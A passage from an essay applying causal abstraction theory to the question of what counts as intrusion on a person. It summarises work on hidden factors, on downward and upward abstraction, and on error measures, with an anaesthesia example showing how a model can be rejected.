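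Saulus and colleagues assume that detailed variables influence one another through a much smaller number of hidden factors. For example, suppose each of a hundred neurons influences each of another hundred. Describing this directly takes 10,000 arrows. If all the influence passes through one factor, 200 arrows are enough, 100 into the factor and 100 out of it. They prove that such factors form a causal abstraction of the detailed system.

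Saulus and colleagues also prove that the factors are unique, apart from simple changes such as relabelling, if each factor has "anchors": some detailed variables that influence only that factor, and others that only that factor influences. This holds even if nobody knows in advance which variables are the anchors. They tested the theory on simulations where they knew the right answer, and examined what their method found in a neural network that does arithmetic.

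A method like this could in principle find variables for a model of a person without relying on anyone's opinion about which ones matter. But those variables might be blood pressure and body temperature instead of perceptions and beliefs, and nothing guarantees a boundary between the variables. The theory also assumes that there are no causal loops, whereas bodies constantly regulate themselves through feedback. Treating a variable at different times as separate variables could solve that problem, but it would require many more measurements.

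### What the theory can offer now

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory, the mathematics of how structures and processes fit together, to bring many of the existing definitions of abstraction into one framework. They say the field has no unified formalism and no consensus about which of several closely related notions suits which situation. Anyone defining intrusion therefore has to choose among several definitions of abstraction rather than adopt a standard one.

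They distinguish between downward and upward abstraction. A downward abstraction starts from a question about the simple model, such as what happens if we set a variable, and finds corresponding questions about the concrete model. An upward abstraction starts from specific interventions on the concrete model and translates those it can into the simple model. They argue that many familiar definitions, although usually presented as upward, are more fundamentally downward. This helps explain why the theory fits intrusion awkwardly, since intruders act on bodies and need not choose acts that correspond to anything in the simple model.

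Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stronger kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the simple model corresponds to its own arrangement of concrete mechanisms. This might help to locate a person's injury by showing that the step from perception to belief had failed while the step from belief to action still worked. They leave open how important this kind of abstraction is and how often typical examples satisfy it.

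Causal abstraction theory can already make disagreements about intrusion more precise. Anyone who says that an act broke a model of a person has to state the translation, the allowed interventions, the environments and the measure of error. The builder who encloses a house in concrete and the owner inside may then find that they agree about every physical fact but disagree about whether the model should include her ability to reach the street.

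The theory also provides ways to show that a proposed model is wrong. Méloux and colleagues explain that requiring the two models to agree under interventions yields an error measure. Suppose a model has a single state called "asleep" and predicts that an alarm will wake anyone in that state with probability 0.95. Five people under general anaesthetic all fail to wake. If the model were right about them, this would happen about three times in ten million, so we can reject the model without knowing what any of the five wanted.

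The modeller could respond by adding a state for anaesthesia, or by excluding anaesthetised people from the model's operating conditions. Either change might be reasonable, but excluding them would also stop the model from detecting anaesthesia given without permission. Because the theory requires the modeller to write down the variables and the conditions, other people can see the change and object to it.
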